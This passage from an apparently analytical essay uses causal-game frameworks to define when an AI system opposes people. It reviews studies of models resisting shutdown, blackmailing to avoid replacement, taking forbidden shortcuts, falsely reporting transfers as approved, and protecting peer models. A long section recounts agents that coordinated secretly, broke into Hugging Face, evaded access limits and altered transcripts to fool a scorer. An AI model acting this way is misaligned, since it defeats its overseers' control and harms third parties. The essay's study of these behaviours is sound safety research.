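Such diagrams normally assume that everyone knows what game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption by giving each agent its own diagram of the situation, which can include the other agents' diagrams, and so on.

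Their main example is an AI under evaluation. It has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 if not. The human can see how capable it is and wants to know whether it reports this truthfully. The AI wrongly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and will reject it if it seems too capable, so it always reports low capabilities. When it is highly capable, the human catches the lie and refuses to deploy it. The AI therefore averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but would have averaged 1 by telling the truth.

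This AI is trying to get past a safeguard that doesn't exist. It still chose its report to counter what it thought the human would do, so a test for opposition has to use the agent's beliefs about the situation, even if they are wrong.

Foxabbott and colleagues also define the depth of an agent's picture of another party. At depth 0, the agent treats the other party as a part of the environment that can't adapt. A depth-0 controller knows that the valve closes after a "high" report, and might keep lying even after the officer starts checking the riverbank. At depth 1, it treats the officer as someone with a picture of their own, and can predict that a failed harvest will lead them to buy a meter. It might then draw only 80 units a year to avoid suspicion. *The Veto Variable* observes that none of the systems in the well-known catalogs of AIs gaming their objectives modeled their overseers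 at all. A depth-0 system could still oppose someone, but it would be much easier to stop.

Other recent work represents nested beliefs differently. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) constructs them automatically. *The Morality Game* (2026), an online platform for studying cooperation, stores players' true and false beliefs about one another's payoffs and likely choices.

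Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) note in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* that an agent can adapt to a change in the game only if it learns of the change before it settles on a policy. If the officer installs a second meter secretly, the controller's next report shows what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, whereas announcing the meter first shows whether the controller changes its reporting in response.

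### A combined test

No standard formal definition of optimizing against a person seems to exist. The closest models make the AI a pure adversary. *Friend or Foe* (2025) defines an adversarial AI as one that minimizes the payoff of a designer who relies on its report when deciding whether to give a treatment. The AI can do this by reporting that useful data is uninformative, so that the designer never treats anyone. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also uses games in which an attacker's only goal is to hurt a defender, because help and harm are easy to define precisely in such games and harder to define elsewhere. Such an AI is hostile, unlike the controller in version B.

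The published parts do suggest a test for opposition, though this combination of them is only an illustration. A system opposes a person if three conditions hold in the system's own picture of the situation:

1. **Purpose.** It chose the action because of how the action would change what the person does or achieves. If that change were guaranteed, another option would have been at least as good.
2. **Defeat.** The person would have done something else if the system had been open about what it was doing and why, and had put no threat or obstacle in their way.
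3. **Choice.** The system itself picked the action, using some information about how the person would respond.

The honest controller meets the first condition but not the second, since the officer knows everything relevant and agrees. The controller with the sealed gauge, which draws 60 units to keep the valve open, also meets the first but not the second. The liar meets all three conditions, and so does the controller that mentions nine good summers but not the missing snow.

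| Case | Purpose | Defeat | Choice | Opposition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the officer's consent by honest argument | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sending the officer a false report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making a chess move that rules out the opponent's winning reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by agreement |
| Ruining a commercial rival by finding a cheaper process | No | Yes | Yes | No |
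| Selling at a loss until a rival closes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A virus evolving to escape immunity | Only in appearance | Yes | No | No |

If the chess opponent were certain to miss the winning reply, the program would take the queen instead of the pawn. Taking the pawn removes a reply the opponent would have played, and being open with the opponent would not have made up for that loss, so the second condition mentions obstacles as well as information.

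The firm with the cheaper process would cut its price even if its rival were sure to survive, but the other firm would have no reason to sell at a loss if its rival had already announced that it was closing.

The virus example shows why the third condition is necessary. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioral definition may apply to any system that adapts to changes. A population of viruses adapts over many generations. If antibodies stopped recognizing a certain protein, selection would stop favoring variants that disguise it. But an analyst has to apply the test to whatever makes the choice, and no single virus makes a choice.

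The second condition depends on how the system expects the person to respond if it openly tells them what it is doing. A standard based on what the person would do if they knew everything the system knows would be too lenient. The hypothetical city planner that faked polls believed the residents would accept its layout if they knew better, so it wouldn't count as opposing them under that standard. It does count under the second condition, because it expected them to reject the plan if it was open about what it was doing.

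Threats are harder to classify. Suppose the controller tells the officer that closing the valve will take the hospital's records offline. If the records are on the controller's computers, which will go down without cooling, this is useful information. If the controller would cut off the hospital only to punish the officer, it is a threat. The officer hears the same sentence either way, but the cases differ in what the controller would do after the valve closed.

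The test also depends on what a person would have done with honest information, which people don't always know about themselves. The answer is fairly clear for a water officer with a written rule about when to close the valve, but there may be no definite answer for someone whose tastes have changed over years of recommendations.

### Removing the reason to influence someone

Some researchers have used these definitions to design agents. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes parts of the world as "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. Its method trains an agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the method replaces that part with an estimate of how it would have developed under some default behavior.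 One special case is rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions.

In their simplest experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns 1. Taking the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The path-specific agent computes every reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

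Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the control incentive on the delicate part, but the agent may still affect it. In a simulation of content recommendation, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues say proving stability is an open problem.

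The officer's decision isn't stable in this sense. Suppose the designers treat it as delicate and take a modest, honest controller as the default. The trained controller then calculates as if the valve will stay open whatever it reports. It draws 100 units because it expects 100,000 jobs from them. It has no reason to lie or to tell the truth, so the method has removed the opposition but left indifference. If the controller happens to report "high", the officer closes the valve and saves the crops, but if it happens to report "low", the crops fail.

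It also depends on estimates that designers may not be able to check. Experiments can't determine how much of a reward came through the delicate part, except for effects one step ahead, so designers need a good simulation or further assumptions.

### An agent that people can stop

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from what a person needs in order to stay in charge. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

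- It is obedient, so it always shuts down properly when the person asks.
- It ensures vigilance, so the person asks whenever letting it continue would be worse than stopping it, given what they can see.
- It is cautious, so shutting it down leaves the person no worse off on average than a neutral level, which counts as 0.

They prove that such an agent has an average value of at least 0 for the person. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. The result is therefore always at least as good as stopping, and by the third requirement, always stopping would average at least 0.

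Suppose the town values a modest data center at 10, a drained reservoir at −50 and a shutdown at 0. The lying controller fails the requirement of vigilance, because the officer would have asked for a shutdown if they had known how much water it was really drawing. The requirement of caution rules out a controller that tells the truth and obeys every order, but first takes over the hospital's records so that the town would value a shutdown at −100. The officer would see the reservoir emptying and rightly leave that controller running, since −50 is better than −100.

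Carey and Everitt compare this with an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. One example is a chatbot that manipulates a user's request and disobeys it, but still works out whether the user would be better off if it stopped. The chatbot does well until the user simply wants it to obey. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance still does at least as well as shutting down would when people's values change, as long as those people remain vigilant.

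This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it is easier to test than one that does. But it permits an agent to work against people in some ways. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person need not stop this agent, because it does more good than harm.

It is also difficult to build, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person. Designers who could specify that could instead tell the agent to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or penalizing side effects.

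They also examine causal indifference, a path-specific objective that ignores the agent's influence on whether the person asks for a shutdown. Unlike the compensating payment described earlier, it prepares the agent for either answer, so the agent avoids creating helpers that would refuse to stop. But it gives the agent no reason to keep the person informed, so a controller built this way might let the officer go on believing an old report.

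### Trying the definitions on language models

An investigator would need the agent's own causal model to apply the intention test exactly. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioral substitute, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two tests agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its behavior only when it gains from the change.

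They use the definition to interpret earlier experiments on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the right. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the agent's behavior, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for running.

They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling for emergency help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that GPT-4 gave the first answer to get the user to call for help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting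 if the user said "apple".

A third trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A simple reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user said they already knew. More plausibly, it refused because the added sentence named the explosive in plain English, which either revealed what the text was about or made harm a greater concern. Ward and colleagues discuss both explanations.

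The same problem would affect a test for opposition. An experimenter might tell a model that the officer is certain not to close the valve, then watch whether the model stops lying. But telling the model this also draws its attention to the valve and might make it suspect a test. Guaranteeing the outcome in several different ways, including some that the prompt never mentions, would give better evidence than using only one.

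*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separately varies what the other party knows, the character the model plays and the objectives in its prompt. All three affected the model's behavior. But when the model played a character whose stated aim was to maximize profit, it became more likely to conceal information even when concealment worked against that aim. The paper concludes that such experiments find real causes of deceptive behavior but do not yet show that the model has a deceptive objective of its own. A model might hide a fact because it is playing someone who hides things, even if doing so doesn't serve that character's aims.

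## What experiments and incidents show about motives

If an AI controller disables the script that would shut it down, that act alone doesn't reveal its motive. The controller may want to finish its jobs, or it may value staying on for its own sake. It may have two conflicting instructions and not know which comes first. It may think someone has set it a puzzle, or it may be playing a rebellious machine from a novel. It may even want to spite its operators.

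These explanations differ in what would make the behavior stop. A controller that wants to finish its jobs should accept a shutdown that comes after the last one. A controller that is confused about its instructions should comply once someone tells it which has priority. Neither change should much affect a controller that values staying on above everything else. An experiment therefore reveals most about a motive when it removes one possible reason and leaves the others, much as the intention test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts. A study that reports only how often models misbehaved can help a company decide whether to release them, but that frequency can't distinguish opposition from confusion.

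### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. According to Thorstad, they counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

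The models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown, so this result is weak evidence about why they resisted. Changing the instructions gave better evidence. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if shutdown interfered with its current task lowered the rate only to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

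Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already run a similar experiment in 2025, in response to an earlier report of such resistance in o3 and other models. They mainly tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By their stricter standard, a model complied only if it asked for the next problem right away. Without advance warning of the shutdown, Gemini did so in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. With a warning and an instruction to allow the shutdown, it complied in 84 percent. When they told it that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep asking for problems, it complied every time. The same wording removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models still complied when also told that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

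The researchers' most useful comparison kept the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time, though a model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply with the original instructions, it also wondered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

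Neither team thinks these experiments show a survival drive. Still, a model that blocks a shutdown script to finish its math problems acts for the same kind of reason as the controller that blocks its switch. The DeepMind experiment shows that the goal behind the resistance came from the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore rank that goal below shutdown, which is reassuring as long as they foresee the conflict.

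There are other reasons not to conclude too much from the resistance that remained. Thorstad points out that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

In the best-known scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatens to reveal the affair unless he cancels the shutdown. This is opposition, because the threat is useful only if it changes what the supervisor does.

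Lynch and colleagues varied two possible reasons for such behavior: a threat to the model, such as a plan to replace it, and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's new direction. When they removed both, none of the tested models misbehaved. Either one alone could be enough. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. In a separate scenario about leaking company secrets, some models leaked because of a goal conflict even though their instructions said that nobody would replace them.

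The blackmail without a goal conflict is harder to explain than the math experiment, because a successor with the same priorities would carry on the work. In the reasons they gave, some models didn't seem to consider the successor in any detail, some doubted that it had the same priorities, and others said that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues thought the cause was probably a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

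The scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, in which a character who learns a secret just before a deadline is expected to use it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in about 55 percent of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognized a test and played along. However, the experimenters didn't control which belief it stated, and something else in a run could have affected both the belief and the blackmail.

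### Useful and useless shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents in duller situations, on ordinary office computing tasks such as keeping a service running when its budget was short. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers varied one feature at a time. Ten models did every version of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, and took the shortcut in 86 (5.1 percent).

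The table shows how these 86 runs were distributed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts of 4 and 37, and the others follow from their percentages and the total.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| The same, with a vague rule in place of a clear one | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
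| The same, with critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, far more than any other change. Making the task sound more important had no effect. An agent that generally liked breaking rules would presumably have broken more of them than these agents did when the official route was open. These agents mostly broke a rule when they couldn't finish the task otherwise, and even then they didn't break one in 173 of 210 runs.

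The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts fits this explanation. When the agents had permission to take a shortcut, they took it 7.6 points more often if it helped with the task. But since they had permission in both versions, this shows that usefulness makes them more likely to take a shortcut, not that it leads them to break rules. The evidence about rule-breaking comes from blocking the official route, which is also limited evidence because the result depends on what bypassing the block involved in each task.

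An agent that was trying to get away with something should behave better when someone is watching. These agents didn't, although 4 and 6 runs are too few to conclude much from.

In 74 of 83 shortcut runs that the researchers could confirm in detail, the agent tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened a document that set out the relevant rule or limit. When one model couldn't close a budget gap through the official route, it took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same block, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some final reports were false, including one that described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved". That claim would be opposition if the model wrote it to keep finance from reversing the transfer, but it could also be a careless summary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say such false reports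 don't establish deliberate deception, and they found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

The behavior also varied between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers either added a reminder of the policy or gave the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck. The drop with the reporting option suggests that the agents were not determined to finish the task by any means available.

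### Models that talk as if they hate people

The agents in these experiments had something to gain from their bad behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found models that sounded hostile for no apparent gain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans.

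In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone did not cause the misalignment. The model that did become misaligned seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would give people dangerous code without telling them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later reported evidence for this inside the model. One pattern of internal activity was strongest on text in which morally dubious characters speak. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in an ordinary model, it gave misaligned answers. When they weakened it in a misaligned model, that model gave fewer. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior removed most of the misalignment.

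On this explanation, the model is closer to an actor stuck in a villain's role than to an agent with harming people as a final goal. A model that plays a villain consistently and has access to real tools could still do real harm. But evidence of hostility in the strict sense would be a model that hurt people on purpose even when this meant giving up something else it pursued, and a model gives up nothing by answering a question.

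### Protecting other models

A model may also work against people to protect another AI. Yujin Potter and colleagues at the University of California (2026) reported that models defied instructions and deceived users to keep other models from being shut down, a behavior they call peer preservation. According to Fortune (2026), this behavior became more common when the models knew that other models existed in the scenario.

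Potter and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may be copying a human pattern, learned from human writing, of protecting loved ones or even strangers. They may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". All of these explanations require the model to know about the other model, so varying that knowledge can't show which is right. Replacing the other model with a person, or with a valuable program that isn't an agent, would help. A model that protected all of them equally would not be showing solidarity with AIs.

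If models have a general aversion to harm, it might also protect people, but using one model to monitor another could be a poor safeguard if models side with AIs against people.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was giving them a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, known as a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the third is a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

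OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

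Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the right way. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

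The investigators had an AI system tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
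| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 percent of the agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 percent to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. Neither account lists harming Hugging Face as a reason.

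The agents' behavior also suggests that they weren't hostile. One agent, which had organized much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest then. Overall activity fell at about the same time, but that is weaker evidence because many of the agents' runs had just ended, apparently for outside reasons.

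The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already computed. An experimenter could test their motives by rerunning the evaluation and telling them how the scorer worked. If the investigators are right, most agents that had computed a flag would submit it and leave Hugging Face alone. Neither report describes such a test.

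The closest thing to a comparison is between tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. That looks like the effect of a blocked official route on a much larger scale. But agents with unsolved tasks had more reason to keep working, and agents that worked longer were more likely to find the messages, so the comparison isn't clean.

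OpenAI thinks that training encouraged this persistence. In a review of one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the model had probed its computing environment more and more often, and had sometimes earned reward by doing so. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found the original, copied it and received credit. Agents with such a history may not have needed a long-term plan to attack Hugging Face, because training had rewarded them for looking for ways around obstacles.

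### Whom the agents meant to deceive

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* lists the agents' attempts "to cover their tracks", and the agents did make such attempts. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own records. About 7 percent managed to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

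Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, it was trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also reports little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents generally described their cheating openly in their written reasoning. This suggests they were thinking about one particular check and not about someone who might later investigate them.

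There were a few exceptions, mostly aimed at Hugging Face. One agent gave a malicious contribution to a private repository a harmless-sounding description. Another considered hiding a method from the other agents in case their use of it led someone to fix the weakness. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of this kind but warn that their search could have missed stronger ones.

At least some of the agents gave people's interests a little weight, but seldom enough to change what they did. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part. One agent kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Another suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, or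 manipulating a person to get past security. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no easy way to report anything. Most agents seem to have thought little about their overseers. If they had been working against their overseers, one would expect more reasoning about how to keep the overseers from finding out.

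The agents thought a great deal about one another. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. This is evidence against the agents having a strong final goal of continuing to run, but many of the volunteers had little to lose because they had nearly used up their computing budget or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. The behavior also doesn't look much like peer preservation, since agents recruited others for these experiments and pressured the reluctant ones, and at least one asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". OpenAI's explanation is that it trains models to work together on some tasks, and that the habit carried over to settings where they were meant to work alone.

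The habit could also override an agent's doubts. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorization and continued. An agent that mistakes another agent's message for permission may do harm with no motive beyond following orders.

### How far to trust the findings

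Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis because the transcripts were too long for three people to read, and the investigators did not check the table of motives carefully. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators say the reports may therefore be too charitable, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception.

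The investigation also dealt almost entirely with July 7 to July 13, although the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems until July 19. It did not examine how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues add that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

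A more general problem is that the main evidence is the reasoning the agents wrote while working, which can be incomplete. It is more believable here because it was so incriminating, and because it fits the behavior of the one agent that lost interest when the attack stopped looking useful. But without a rerun in which the stated reasons no longer apply, nobody can say how much of the behavior would have disappeared.

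### Means, opposition and side effects

If the investigators are broadly right, the attack included several of the relations to people that earlier sections separated.

| Who or what it affected | What the agents did | Why | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face's private data | Copied it without permission | It might help them pass | Use of Hugging Face as a means |
| Hugging Face's security | Worked around checks and used misleading descriptions | The checks would have stopped them | Opposition |
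| Hugging Face's staff | Left them a break-in to contain | No apparent reason | Side effect |
| The scorer | Studied it and tried to fool it | They expected it to reject them | Opposition to the people who set the test |
| OpenAI's limits on internet access | Got around them | The limits kept them from information | Opposition |
| OpenAI's human overseers | Altered records that people also read | To fool the scorer | Side effect, as far as anyone knows |

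The scorer is a program, but it carries out a decision made by people, just as an automatic valve would carry out the water officer's decision. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could use particular weaknesses, and the agents were trying to make it look as if they had used them. The check they expected didn't exist, but that doesn't change their motive, because they chose their actions to defeat it.

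A clearer example of a side effect occurred on July 4, a few days before the attack, when agents used an internal OpenAI service so heavily that it stopped working. The outage led to a security investigation, and when OpenAI rebuilt the service, it erased the messages that earlier agents had left there for one another. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted the outage, which deprived them of something they had found useful.

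The overseers are the hardest to classify. Anyone at OpenAI who relied on an altered transcript would have been misled, whether or not the agent had a human reader in mind, and in that respect the overseers were like the farmers in version A. But these agents tried to deceive whatever they thought would decide their score, which they believed was a program. If they had believed that a person would read the transcripts and decide, the same motive would have given them a reason to deceive that person.
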